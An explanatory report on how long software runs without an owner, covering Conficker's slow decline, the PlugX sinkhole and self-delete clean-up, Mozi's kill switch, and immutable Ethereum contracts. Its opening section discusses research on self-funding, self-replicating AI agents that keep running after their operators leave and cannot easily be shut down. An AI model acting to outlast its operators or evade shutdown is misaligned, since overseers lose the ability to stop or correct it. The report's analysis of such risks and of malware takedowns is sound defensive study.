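# How long software keeps running with no owner, from botnets to immutable contracts

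## What it means for software to run without an owner

Conficker is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It appeared in November 2008 and its makers abandoned it around 2009, but it was still turning up in industrial networks in 2026. In *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT*, Carhart and Hoff (2026), who respond to security incidents for the industrial security company Dragos, describe it as still spreading through the Windows flaw it exploited in 2008. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run places such as factories, refineries and power plants.) Nobody sends Conficker orders any more, and most of the internet addresses it checks for them have expired or now belong to others.

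Ownerless software keeps running although nobody controls it any longer, or nobody can. Examples include Conficker, other networks of infected computers whose operators have gone silent, and blockchain programs that their own authors cannot switch off. Cryptocurrency accounts whose keys are lost raise many of the same questions.

Security staff study these cases because they have to clean them up. Writers on AI want to know how hard it would be to stop a program that funds itself. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out what self-funding requires of an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through other software. Over a day or a week, the agent's expected revenue must at least equal its bills for model calls, tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Such an agent could go on working after its operator lost interest or disappeared. Qu and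 colleagues concede that no fully independent agent of this kind exists yet. They cite early malware, botnets and blockchains as precedents, which began as fringe systems but had lasting effects.

Other sources draw on the same history. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that once an agent has left its first machine and started copying itself, there is no single off switch. A forum post, *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, argues that nobody has ever eradicated malware by pulling a plug, so nobody should expect to stop a more capable program that way. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses the 2017 WannaCry worm more narrowly, to estimate how much economic damage worms might do if AI helped more people to build them.

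These arguments need a base rate, meaning how often, or for how long, something happened in comparable past cases. It is hard to judge which cases are comparable. Conficker has lasted on hardware that its victims paid for, while an agent that rents its servers has to find the money every month. The sample is also skewed, because the known cases are the ones that lasted long enough for somebody to write about them.

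### How software loses its owner

In this report, a program's owner is anyone who can still change it or switch it off, whether or not they hold the copyright.

The simplest way for software to lose its owner is for the maker to walk away, as Conficker's did. Nothing breaks when this happens, and the maker may still have the means of control saved on a disk and could in principle come back.

Police may also arrest the maker. The arrest alone doesn't stop the software on the infected machines. But if the police get the operator's servers and passwords, they become the software's new owner and have a motive to shut it down.

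A maker who is still free and interested can also lose control by losing the private key, the secret number needed to sign valid orders, updates or payments. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) lists three ways this can happen on a blockchain: the owner dies, the owner loses the words used to restore a lost key, or the organisation that held control dissolves. The paper is speculative design built around an invented technical standard dated 2035, but its underlying observation applies to present systems. Keys do not expire, and the network cannot distinguish a dead owner from an inactive one. Careful owners split control between several keys. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gives the example of an account with seven keys, any four of which must sign. Its holders can lose three keys and still access the money, but losing a fourth locks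 them out.

Finally, a developer can build a program so that nobody ever holds a key to it. Some blockchain programs are built this way, and their developers usually regard it as a selling point because users don't have to trust the developer.

Software whose operator does almost nothing is hard to distinguish from software with no owner. Suppose somebody holds the key to a network of infected machines but last used it three years ago. From any one of those machines, the network looks exactly as it would if it had been abandoned. Most claims that a piece of malware has no owner are therefore inferences from a lack of orders, and a single new order can overturn them.

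### Orders, costs and removal: the case of a bot

The label "ownerless" covers so many situations that it helps to ask three questions about each case: who can still give the program orders, who pays to run it, and what someone would have to remove to stop it.

A botnet is a network of infected machines (bots) that can be given orders together through a command channel. The orders might be to send spam, flood a website with traffic or install another program. In the oldest design, the malware on each machine contacts one fixed server for instructions, so whoever seizes that server can stop orders from reaching the whole botnet. Malware makers found ways around this. Conficker, for example, computes a changing list of domain names and tries to reach them, so its operator only had to register one name on the list and wait for the bots to connect. Defenders who work out the same list can register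 the names first and point them at a sinkhole, a server of their own that sends the bots no orders.

A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server. In Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, the infected machines contact one another directly and pass on tasks and updates. Carhart and Hoff judge that this makes it resilient to takedown, an organised attempt to shut down a botnet or cut it off from its operator.

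Being able to send orders to bots is often not enough to control them, because many accept only orders with a valid digital signature. The maker generates two linked numbers, keeps one as the private key, and builds the other, the public key, into the malware. To issue an order, the maker computes a third number, the signature, from the private key and the text of the order. A bot then uses the public key to verify that the signature fits that exact order. Changing one character of the order makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the public key to forge a signature. The police may therefore control every server and still be unable to give the bots an instruction. If the maker loses the private key, the bots keep checking for orders that nobody can sign. Without the signature check, anyone who captures the command channel can take over the bots.

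The owner of an infected computer pays for its power and hardware, usually without knowing it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an experimental worm that also uses its victims' computers. It runs its language model on them, so it has no account that an AI company could close.

Botnets are hard to remove because cutting the command channel leaves the malware on the infected machines, where it stays until someone cleans it off. If the malware also spreads, as a worm does, defenders have to remove it faster than it infects new machines. Qu and colleagues describe the same condition for agents that copy themselves, whose line of copies persists as long as new ones start faster than defenders shut down old ones. Carhart and Hoff regularly see contractors' laptops and USB drives bring back old infections, which is one of the main reasons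 clean-ups fail.

### Contracts and wallets

A blockchain is a public database stored as identical copies on many computers, called nodes. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, also stores programs called smart contracts. Each one runs when someone sends it a transaction and pays the fee.

*Technical intro to Ethereum* describes how a contract runs. A user writes a request naming the contract and the function to run, signs it with a private key, attaches a fee and broadcasts it. A validator, a participant who has put down a deposit as a guarantee of honest work, gathers this and other requests into a block. The other nodes run the same code on the same data and check that they get the same result. If they do, the block joins the chain, and every copy of the database changes in the same way. The network destroys part of the fee and pays the rest to the validator.

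An Ethereum contract runs only when called and otherwise sits in the network's database. The network's thousands of computers run around the clock, although *What is Ethereum?*, an introductory page on the network's website, describes the programs themselves as doing so.

The documentation's teaching example, a cupcake vending machine, shows what an owner's key does and does not do. The contract records the address that deployed it as the owner and starts with a stock of 100. Anyone can buy cupcakes for one ether (Ethereum's currency) each, but only the owner can refill the machine. If the owner loses the key, sales continue until the stock runs out, and then every purchase fails permanently because nobody can refill it. The ether already paid is also stuck, but it would be stuck even if the owner had kept the key, because the sample code has no function for withdrawing it.

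The power to give a contract orders depends on what its author wrote into the code. Nobody, including the author, can change or switch off an immutable contract; people can only call the functions it offers. Each caller pays for that one run, and an idle contract costs its author nothing. *What is Ethereum?*, a promotional page, says that taking down a single program would cost billions, since an attacker would have to take over the entire network. That estimate leaves out another route, which is for the people who run the nodes to agree to change the record. The page's timeline mentions that they split the chain in 2016, after someone drained $60 million from a contract called The DAO.

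A wallet is simpler still, consisting of a private key and the balance it controls, which is an entry in the shared database. Only the key holder can move the balance. Storing it costs the holder nothing, because the network keeps all balances as part of its normal operation. If the key is lost, the balance stays publicly visible but nobody can spend it. The wallet has no running process that could stop. An AI agent that pays its running costs from such a wallet is less durable. Hu and Fangting point out that it can go bankrupt and freeze, and that anyone can restart it later by topping up the balance.

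### Four meanings of "still running"

A report that an old program is "still alive" may mean that it is still installed, spreading, accepting commands or doing harm, and often only some of these are true.

A copy of a program can survive without being installed. *Would You Still Love Me If I Were a Worm?* (Douglas, 2026) describes a USB drive carrying Conficker that someone plugged into a protected workstation in August 2026. Security software flagged the file, and nothing ran.

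Malware can keep spreading without anyone commanding it. In InternetNews' *Researchers*, an article from Conficker's early period, an analyst named Schouwenberg said that a group of security companies was keeping anyone from taking command of the botnet, and that nothing was happening except that it continued to grow. On networks with no internet connection, Sality's botnet functions usually do not work, but it keeps infecting files. WannaCry does not spread if it can reach a particular domain name, so a researcher slowed the outbreak across the internet by registering that name in 2017. Carhart and Hoff explain that the worm cannot reach the name from an isolated network, so it keeps spreading there.

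Malware can also do harm without receiving commands. In 2016 the Conficker worm was found at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany, where it had probably arrived on a USB drive. According to CyOTE (2025), a research programme on attacks against industrial systems, the plant's internal network was cut off from the internet, so no remote operator could have reached the infected machines. Staff still had to wipe them and scan all the others, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, records a temporary shutdown while they did so. The disruption came largely from the clean-up. At other sites, Carhart and Hoff have seen the worm do damage directly, with old infections using up memory and crashing ageing machines until production suffered.

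The published figures on Conficker measure different things. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reports more than 2.5 million successful infections during 2017. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* cites a March 2016 report in which the security firm Check Point attributed to Conficker 20 percent of the attacks its systems recognised. The CyberScoop figure counts infections over a year, so a machine that was repeatedly cleaned and reinfected could be counted several times. Check Point's figure is a share of attacks, which can rise because other malware has declined. In a blog post, *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), Carhart writes that 10 to 70 distinct worms in a single industrial network is not uncommon. None of these figures shows how many machines were infected at any one moment or whether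 anyone controls the worm.

How long a contract stays installed is the easiest thing to measure but nearly useless, because a contract that nobody can delete stays installed for as long as the network lasts, whether a million people use it or none do. Contracts also do not spread. It is more informative to measure how often people still call a contract and what those calls accomplish, which may be useful rather than harmful. Ethereum is 11 years old, so no contract on it has yet lasted as long as Conficker.

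## Conficker, an abandoned worm that died out slowly

### From outbreak to abandonment

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft patched a flaw that let outsiders run code on Windows machines over the network. Four weeks later Conficker was exploiting it. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) tracks the outbreak through traffic sent to a large block of almost unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic comes from software probing the internet at random. Before 21 November, at most 3,222 addresses an hour were probing for the service that Conficker attacks. By early evening that day the figure was 114,911, even though an apparent bug in the worm's random number generator kept its random probes from reaching three quarters of all internet addresses.

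*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), the most detailed study of how the worm declined, reports that about a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then the worm's makers had released a second version that also spread through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer kept it out.

Each day, every copy of the worm fed the date into the same generator, a formula that turns one starting number into a long series of random-looking ones, so all the copies produced the same list of 250 domain names. A copy ran an update from one of those domains only if the update carried a valid signature from the worm's makers.

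Defenders recovered the generator by analyzing the worm's code. They then had to block all 250 names a day, or about 91,000 a year, because the makers needed only one. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers, domain registries and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. The group registered or blocked each day's names before the makers could register them, and pointed many of them to sinkhole servers.

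In March the group made two small mistakes, and the makers used them to update part of the botnet to a version called Conficker C. This version generated 50,000 domain names a day under about a hundred different domain endings, so the group had to persuade many more registries to help. InternetNews' *Conficker* reported 300,000 blocked domains shortly before the new list came into use on 1 April. Each machine tried only 500 of the day's names, chosen at random, so one registered name would reach about 1 percent of the machines in a day. That could be enough to start an update spreading, because Conficker C machines could also pass updates directly to one another.

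On 9 April, the machines infected with Conficker C received another update, which installed a program selling fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought it. The botnet went quiet after that.

A year later, security researchers still disagreed about whether Conficker's makers had given it up. Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec told Dark Reading (2010) that the makers had effectively abandoned the botnet in May 2009, because so many people were watching it that using it might expose them. Andre DiMino of the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks botnets, doubted that anyone would completely give up such a large asset. Marc Maiffret of FireEye, another security company, thought the makers could still control it and that they "just have their foot off the gas".

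Weafer seems to have been right. Asghari and colleagues treated the botnet as long abandoned in 2015, and Carhart and Hoff describe it as headless in 2026. But the Working Group had taken away only the domain names, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the makers ever lost their private key. In 2011 the FBI and foreign police arrested several people connected with the fake antivirus scheme. Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's makers, and CyberScoop reported in 2017 that nobody had claimed the reward.

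A report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security said the Working Group's greatest success was keeping the botnet out of its author's hands. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the report considered the group's greatest failure to be that it never fully cleaned the infected machines, but added that this may have been an unrealistic goal.

### Counting machines from a sinkhole

Estimates of how many machines remained infected vary widely. Dark Reading put the number at 6.5 million in April 2010. SecurityWeek later reported that at least four million internet addresses a day were contacting Conficker's update servers, and estimated from this that about two million PCs had the first two versions of the worm.

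Counting IP addresses is an unreliable way to count infected machines. Many internet providers change a customer's address from time to time, so one infected computer can appear in the logs under several. In Germany the address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer might keep one for months, so a week's count of addresses made Germany look much worse than it was. Counts can also be too low, because a whole office may share one address and some machines never appear in the logs. Aben compared two sources for 25 January 2009. A sinkhole had logged 1.51 million addresses and the block of unused addresses had received probes from 1.27 million, but only 580,722 appeared in both. Some of the probes may have come from other software, but Aben still thought that a significant share of infected machines might be missing from both sources.

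Asghari and colleagues had the Working Group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker suited their study because its makers had abandoned it and Microsoft had already issued the patches, so the trend in infections after the peak mostly reflected clean-up. For most botnets, the trend would also reflect the operator's countermeasures.

To limit the effect of changing addresses, the researchers averaged hourly counts of unique addresses, since few machines change address within an hour. The hourly figure is too low because many computers are off at any given time, but the rate of decline is still correct if the figure is too low by a steady factor. They divided by each country's number of broadband subscribers to compare countries of different sizes. They also discarded the tenth of weekly values furthest from the median of the surrounding two months, because sinkhole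 failures had produced sudden false drops. They kept 62 of 64 candidate countries, leaving out India, where providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia, where the data had gaps lasting months.

### A model of growth and decay

The curves had the same general shape in every country. Infections rose quickly, levelled off and then fell gradually. Asghari and colleagues described this with two formulas joined at the peak, which comes at time T:

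bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), for t before T

bots(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − T)), for t from T onward

The upper formula is logistic growth. The number of bots at first grows in proportion to how many there already are, at rate r, then more slowly as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines. It approaches a ceiling K and reaches half of K at time t₀. The lower formula is exponential decay, in which the botnet loses the same fraction of its remaining machines every week. H is the botnet's peak size, equal to the value of the upper formula at T, so the two curves meet. The decay rate γ (gamma) measures the speed of clean-up.

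They had first tried the standard epidemic models. The simplest one assumes that a recovered patient cannot catch the disease again, but companies had to clean the same networks repeatedly. For some countries, quite different parameter values also fitted equally well, so those values were useless for comparing policies. The two-part curve does not explain the mechanism, but it accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation over time in every country.

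Infection peaks cluster around the end of 2010. No patch or arrest explains the timing, since the patches were out by early 2009 and the arrests came in mid-2011, after the decline had begun. Asghari and colleagues think the worm ran out of machines to infect.

The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, which means the botnet shrank by 37 percent a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52)). It shrank by 23 percent a year in the slowest countries, where the weekly rate was around 0.005, and by more than half in the fastest.

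### Why some countries cleaned up faster

Several governments and industry bodies had set up national anti-botnet centres by then. Germany's opened in 2010. It identified infected customers, had their internet providers notify them, and offered removal tools and a call centre. If such centres worked, Conficker infections should have fallen faster in the countries that had them.

Asghari and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly Conficker infections declined between countries with anti-botnet centres and those without (rank-sum test, p = 0.54). If the centres had no effect at all, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about half the time. Only a handful of the 62 countries had a centre, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker took place before it opened.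 Still, a large effect should have been visible. The centres were also in a position to reach most of the bots, which were on the networks of the consumer internet providers they worked with. The Netherlands was a partial exception. Clean-up went faster on those providers' networks than on other Dutch networks, and their share of the country's bots fell from 72 percent in 2010 to 37 percent in 2013.

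A country's technical development and its use of unlicensed software mattered much more, at least for how many machines caught the worm. Asghari and colleagues estimated the peak number of infections per user of Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable systems. Countries with a high rate of unlicensed software had peaks 5.5 times as high as equally developed countries with a low rate. Countries with low development had peaks 2.2 times as high as highly developed countries with the same rate of unlicensed software. ("High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.) Together the two factors explained 78 percent of the variation in peaks. Unlicensed software probably matters because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable their copy, and so get neither the patch nor Microsoft's automatic removal tool.

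According to the paper's conclusion, these factors influenced clean-up as well as spread, but the regression covers only the height of the infection peak. That height is a poor guide to how quickly a country cleaned up, since Belarus had the fastest clean-up and a peak well above the median.

The study tested whether the speed of clean-up could be explained by people replacing their computers. The rank correlation between the decay of Conficker and the decline of XP and Vista was weak, at 0.26. In many countries, the botnet shrank more slowly than the use of those systems. The people whose machines stayed infected were therefore less likely than average to upgrade, and a botnet that remains on such people's machines will last.

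Internet providers could have pressed the owners of infected machines to act, but cleaning up a customer's machine costs money. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers saw Conficker as a low risk because it had no working command channel. Jisc (2014), which runs the network used by British universities, gave a similar reason for switching off its own Conficker monitoring that February. The system was producing a handful of alerts a day about malware that posed little threat, although Jisc kept passing on reports from others. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues they had notified customers, but some customers ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

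Asghari and colleagues think it is a mistake to ignore a neutralised botnet, because a machine that still has Conficker is open to other malware. They compared Conficker's sinkhole logs with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer botnet that defenders were still fighting to control. Over six weeks in late 2014, about 284,000 of the 1.9 million addresses in the GameOver Zeus logs, or 15 percent, also appeared in Conficker's. When they matched addresses day by day, to reduce the error from changing addresses, the overlap was 6 percent. Shared addresses could inflate both figures, because two computers in one office would look like one machine with two infections. But each botnet had infected only a small percentage of all broadband subscribers, so even 6 percent is far more than chance would produce.

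### How many machines should be left

A constant decay rate implies a half-life, the time in which the number of infected machines falls by half. At the median rate of 0.009 per week, the half-life is ln 2 / 0.009, or about 77 weeks. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study's data ended in September 2014. The table starts from one million infected machines and runs the model forward 12 years, or 624 weeks, to 2026.

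| Decay rate per week | Fall per year | Half-life | Machines left in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (slow countries) | 23% | 139 weeks | about 44,000 |
| 0.009 (median) | 37% | 77 weeks | about 3,600 |
| 0.0133 (fast countries) | 50% | 52 weeks | about 240 |

Later counts suggest that the real decline was slower. In October 2015 the security company Farsight reported over 700,000 infected addresses in *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole* (DomainTools, 2015). At the median rate, about 600,000 machines should have been left by then, which is close enough given that addresses and machines are different things. But Farsight also reported that check-in traffic had largely levelled off, which would not happen if the botnet were losing 37 percent of its machines a year. eWeek later reported about 600,000 addresses, based on Working Group data.

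The most recent worldwide estimate appears to be from 2019, at about 500,000 infected machines. For that year, the model gives roughly 107,000 at the median rate and 290,000 at the slow one. These counts come from different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the methods probably don't account for all of it. There seems to be no public worldwide count for 2026 to compare with the model's 3,600.

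We would expect a long tail like this if some machines are cleaned quickly and others hardly ever. As the quickly cleaned machines disappear, the rest make up more of the remaining infections, so the overall rate of decline falls even though each machine's chance of being cleaned stays the same.

Suppose that 950,000 of the million machines disappear at a rate of 0.0094 a week and the other 50,000 at 0.001. The overall rate at the start is almost exactly 0.009. After four years, about as long as the decline that Asghari and colleagues could observe, the total is only 14 percent higher than it would be at a uniform 0.009, which would be hard to notice in noisy data. After 12 years, about 29,000 machines remain, eight times the uniform prediction, and more than nine tenths of them belong to the slow group. Extrapolating from the early years of a clean-up therefore underestimates how long the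 last machines stay infected. Reinfection prolongs the decline further, because old machines that catch the worm again return to the count.

Some of the machines that stayed infected were in hospitals. Many older health care devices cannot run security software, and health care accounted for 41 percent of the infections in CyberScoop's 2017 figure, from the security company Trend Micro. That percentage partly depends on who buys Trend Micro's products, so it does not measure health care's share of the surviving botnet.

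### Old worms in industrial networks

Some of the slowest Conficker infections to disappear are in factories, refineries and power plants. Many of their networks have no outside connection, so the worm on them never reaches a sinkhole and internet-wide counts miss it. Carhart and Hoff report a growing number of calls from companies that have installed network monitoring for the first time and found infections many years old. They see only the companies that ask for help, so their experience doesn't show how common the problem is. Trend Micro found Conficker on hundreds of industrial computers in 2020. Some of it was still spreading by guessing passwords, even on newer versions of Windows.

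Office computers usually last three to seven years, but companies buy industrial equipment to run for decades. Carhart and Hoff describe a refinery control system, installed in 2003, whose operators may still use Windows XP. Replacing the computer may cost millions, because the vendor has to certify the new one, engineers have to check that the industrial process still behaves as it should, and the plant has to stop while they do the work. Sometimes the vendor has gone out of business, or the engineer who built the system has died without leaving any documentation.

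Patching is often no easier, because installing even a vendor-approved patch takes downtime that a plant may get once or twice a year, if at all. Blocking the file-sharing protocol that Conficker uses can cut the operators' screens off from the machinery they control. Modern antivirus products don't run on the oldest versions of Windows, and Carhart and Hoff found no fully supported commercial product that gives those versions real-time protection. Old antivirus installation discs don't help much, since the programs on them can no longer download descriptions of current malware.

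Cleaning the machines by hand is also risky. Carhart and Hoff have worked on cases where systems ran for years with a dormant infection, then failed when somebody tried to remove it. Many sites have never tested restoring a system from backup, and the backup may also contain the worm. On a shared network, one machine that still has Conficker can reinfect a cleaned neighbour almost at once. Carhart and Hoff therefore advise closing the worm's routes first, by dividing up the network, locking down shared folders and controlling USB drives, and only then cleaning the machines.

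A quiet infection also tends to weaken the defences around it. When a worm has done no obvious harm for seven years, its alerts are easy to ignore. Antivirus subscriptions lapse, crashed security programs stay off, and firewall exceptions accumulate. Carhart and Hoff warn against simply tolerating the worm, because ageing hardware becomes less able to handle the extra load and an intruder could use the same weaknesses to get in. For most stable infections, they recommend a planned clean-up during a scheduled shutdown. If that is too dangerous, they accept a documented decision to leave the worm in place and monitor it, in some cases until the company replaces the whole system.

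## PlugX and Mozi, two botnets ended by their own commands

For years, machines infected with Conficker contacted the Working Group's sinkholes, but the group could not order them to delete the worm because Conficker accepted only updates signed by its makers. In two later cases, somebody did send a removal order. French police and their partners told copies of the PlugX worm to delete themselves, and an unidentified sender disabled much of Mozi, a botnet of home routers and similar devices. But PlugX survives on USB drives and offline machines, and *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) still found about 12,500 devices a day with active Mozi infections in 2025.

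### A spying tool that spread too far

PlugX lets an outsider browse, copy and delete files on a Windows computer. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, front companies linked to China's Ministry of State Security first developed it in 2008, and many of the country's espionage groups have used it since. In 2020 one of them, which security companies call Mustang Panda, added the ability to spread on USB drives, apparently to reach computers with no internet connection. The US Department of Justice says in *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (2025) that the Chinese government paid the group to develop this version.

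SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* describes how the PlugX worm spreads. On an infected drive, the worm moves the owner's files into another folder and leaves a shortcut with the drive's name in their place. Clicking the shortcut starts the worm and opens a window showing the files, so the drive seems to work normally. The worm copies itself to the computer, sets itself to run whenever Windows starts, and checks every 30 seconds for another drive to infect. It also collects certain files in a hidden folder on the drive, so documents can leave an isolated machine.

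In 2023 the security company Sophos reported that one PlugX variant had appeared in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and in Ghana, 10,000 miles away, the following January, with more infections in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria (Szappanos, *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*). All the copies connected to a single IP address, which the makers had written into the code.

In September 2023, Aimé and Meslay of the French security company Sekoia took over that address (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). Nothing answered when they probed it, so they bought it for $7 and put a simple web server there. They had expected a few thousand infected computers, but the server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second.

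In six months, more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted the sinkhole, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day. The daily figure is the better guide to the botnet's size, because machines whose addresses change are counted more than once in the six-month total, as happened in counts of Conficker. SecurityWeek also reports 20,000 new infections a day, but changing addresses could account for much of that.

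Sekoia suspects that the makers abandoned the address because the worm had spread out of control. A server meant for spying on chosen targets was of little use once many thousands of other computers were also connecting to it.

### One reply deletes the worm

An infected computer contacts the address and waits for a command. The worm encrypts this traffic with RC4, a cipher that uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. The first part of the key is in every copy of the worm, so anyone who has captured a copy can read it. The server sets the second part and sends it with its reply. The worm never checks for a signature or any other proof that the server belongs to its makers. Aimé and Meslay could therefore send commands to every machine that contacted the address, as could anyone able to intercept the traffic on its way there.

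Researchers worked out two ways to clean computers infected with PlugX. One used the worm's own self-delete command, which the server could trigger on any infected computer by sending the same single reply. This didn't clean infected USB drives, so a drive could reinfect a computer after the worm had been deleted.

The other method took six replies, which made the worm create a file, write a small program into it and run it. This program removed the worm from the computer. If an infected drive was plugged in, the program cleaned the drive too and moved the owner's files back to where they belonged. But it ran only once, so it missed any drive that wasn't plugged in at the time. Aimé and Meslay considered this method very intrusive, because it rearranged folders and deleted the files that the worm had collected.

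The clean-up campaign mostly used the self-delete command because it carried less risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The command was already in the worm and removed only what the worm had installed. The alternative meant running new code on thousands of unfamiliar machines and altering their owners' drives.

### Permission to clean other people's computers

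Even the self-delete command runs on a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* (2024), sworn by an FBI agent in the PlugX case, cites a US law against sending commands that intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. The law defines damage to include impairing the availability of a program, which, read literally, could cover deleting the worm. Police had remotely removed malware before, including that of another botnet, Emotet, with an update in 2021. But Sekoia was a private company, and the computers contacting its server were in more than 170 countries.

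Sekoia left the decision to each country's authorities, an arrangement it called sovereign disinfection. According to The Record, a country's police or computer emergency team would send Sekoia a list of the networks it wanted cleaned. For the next three months, the sinkhole would answer any PlugX request from those networks with a removal order. Sekoia could not safely rely on the apparent location of an IP address instead, because some computers reach the internet through another country, for example by satellite.

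French police had control of the server by July 2024, according to Courthouse News, and the clean-up began that month. The police offered the tool to other countries through Europol, the European Union's police agency. SC Media's *Joint France-Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections* reports that the operation had cleaned devices at a hundred organisations in France, Portugal, Slovakia, Austria, Croatia and Malta in little more than a week.

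Infosecurity Magazine's final figures show that 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's logs, 22 expressed interest in removing the worm, and ten went ahead. The sinkhole sent 59,475 removal orders to 5,539 IP addresses, or nearly 11 per address. Some of the repeat orders probably went to offices with many infected computers behind one address, and others to computers that had been reinfected from a drive.

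In the United States, the FBI needed a warrant. A federal rule allows one judge to authorise remote searches of computers across the country if hackers have damaged machines in at least five court districts. The first PlugX warrant was issued on 28 August 2024. When an infected computer called the server, the FBI and the French police first had the worm report the machine's IP address, to confirm that it was in the United States. They then sent the self-delete command. The worm erased its files and start-up settings, stopped running, and left a short script that deleted the program and then itself. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. The warrant did not allow agents to copy the contents of anyone's computer.

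Each warrant lasted 14 days, and because the FBI had to wait for infected machines to call in, it kept applying for new ones. In the ninth application, in December 2024, the agent reported that the rate of disinfection had stayed consistent and that many US computers still had the worm. The rate should have been falling by then if the operation had been running out of infected machines.

The agent also asked the court to keep the operation secret until 11 January 2025, in case the hackers responded by changing the malware. The affidavit describes Mustang Panda as still deploying this variant, whereas Sekoia regarded the botnet as abandoned. The two views are partly compatible, because the hackers could no longer give orders through the address they had lost, but they were still at work and might have found another way to reach the machines.

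The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, and the Department of Justice put the final total at about 4,258 US computers and networks cleaned. At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but that count overstates the number of infected machines because a machine's address can change. The FBI may therefore have cleaned more than a tenth of them. Worldwide, the clean-up looks small. Even if the international count of 5,539 addresses excludes the US total, the two together come to only about a tenth of the addresses that contacted the sinkhole on a single day in early 2024.

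A removal command can reach only computers that contact the server, so it misses the isolated machines that Mustang Panda designed this version to infect. Infected drives also keep their copies of the worm until somebody cleans them. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way the worm spread made it "nearly unstoppable".

### Mozi, a botnet that checks signatures

Researchers at 360 Netlab, part of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, discovered Mozi in September 2019 and described it in *Mozi, Another Botnet Using DHT*. It infects routers, video recorders and similar devices by guessing weak passwords or exploiting known flaws. Each infected device serves the malware to the devices it infects, so there is no central download server for police to shut down.

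Mozi's bots find one another through the system that BitTorrent file-sharing programs use to locate other users without a central index. A new bot contacts well-known public BitTorrent servers and requests participants whose identifiers start with a run of eights, which marks them as Mozi bots. It then keeps a list of 128 others. The bots pass orders to one another in a 528-byte configuration file that includes a 96-byte digital signature.

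Anyone can write a program that imitates a Mozi bot, and 360 Netlab used one to join the network and watch it. But such a program can't give the other bots orders, because they check each configuration's signature so that the network, in Netlab's words, "cannot be stolen by others".

By 2021 Netlab had counted 1.5 million infected devices, 830,000 of them in China. Like Sekoia's 2.5 million addresses, this was a running total. The highest daily count was 160,000, in September 2020, according to The Record's *Mozi botnet authors arrested in China*.

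Netlab helped Chinese police find Mozi's suspected creators and announced their arrest in July 2021. The authorities released no names or details. A month later, Netlab reported in *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots* that Mozi was still infecting new devices every day. Netlab expected the botnet to shrink gradually but thought it might survive for a long time. Daniel Smith of the security company Radware also expected a slow death as people restarted, updated or replaced their devices. He compared Mozi to Hoaxcalls, a botnet that kept infecting devices for months after its takedown in 2020.

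### An update that switched bots off

Mozi's activity collapsed two years after the arrests. *Who killed Mozi?*, by the Slovak security company ESET, dates the drop to 8 August 2023 in India and 16 August in China. On 27 September, ESET researchers found a configuration file that instructed bots to download and install an update. The sender transmitted it eight times.

The update was a kill switch. It stopped the Mozi program and replaced it, shut down some of the device's services, including remote login, and blocked several network ports. Like Mozi, it started whenever the device did. The device stopped attacking others but still had somebody else's program on it. A later version also contacted a remote server, and ESET thinks this was to count the devices the update had reached.

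The kill switch shared code with the original Mozi, and the configuration file carried a valid signature, so the sender had the private keys. Based on this evidence, ESET suggests that the sender was either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced the creators to cooperate. In ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch*, the researcher Bešina argues that the sequence, with India affected first and China a week later, points to a deliberate takedown.

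The arrests make the police explanation plausible, but they don't explain why the police would have waited two years. A valid signature proves only that the sender had the keys, so police who had seized them, or a thief, could have signed the update without the creators' help. ESET caught the file about six weeks after activity fell in China, so we can reasonably infer, but not confirm, that the same update caused the August collapse.

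### Why Mozi is still spreading

In 2025, Mohammed and colleagues at Delft University of Technology set out to find what was left of Mozi. They monitored blocks of unused internet addresses, as Aben had done for Conficker, but their system also accepted incoming connections. Mozi attacks any port that responds, without checking what is behind it, so the researchers could identify bots by the exploits they sent. They also queried bots for their lists of other bots.

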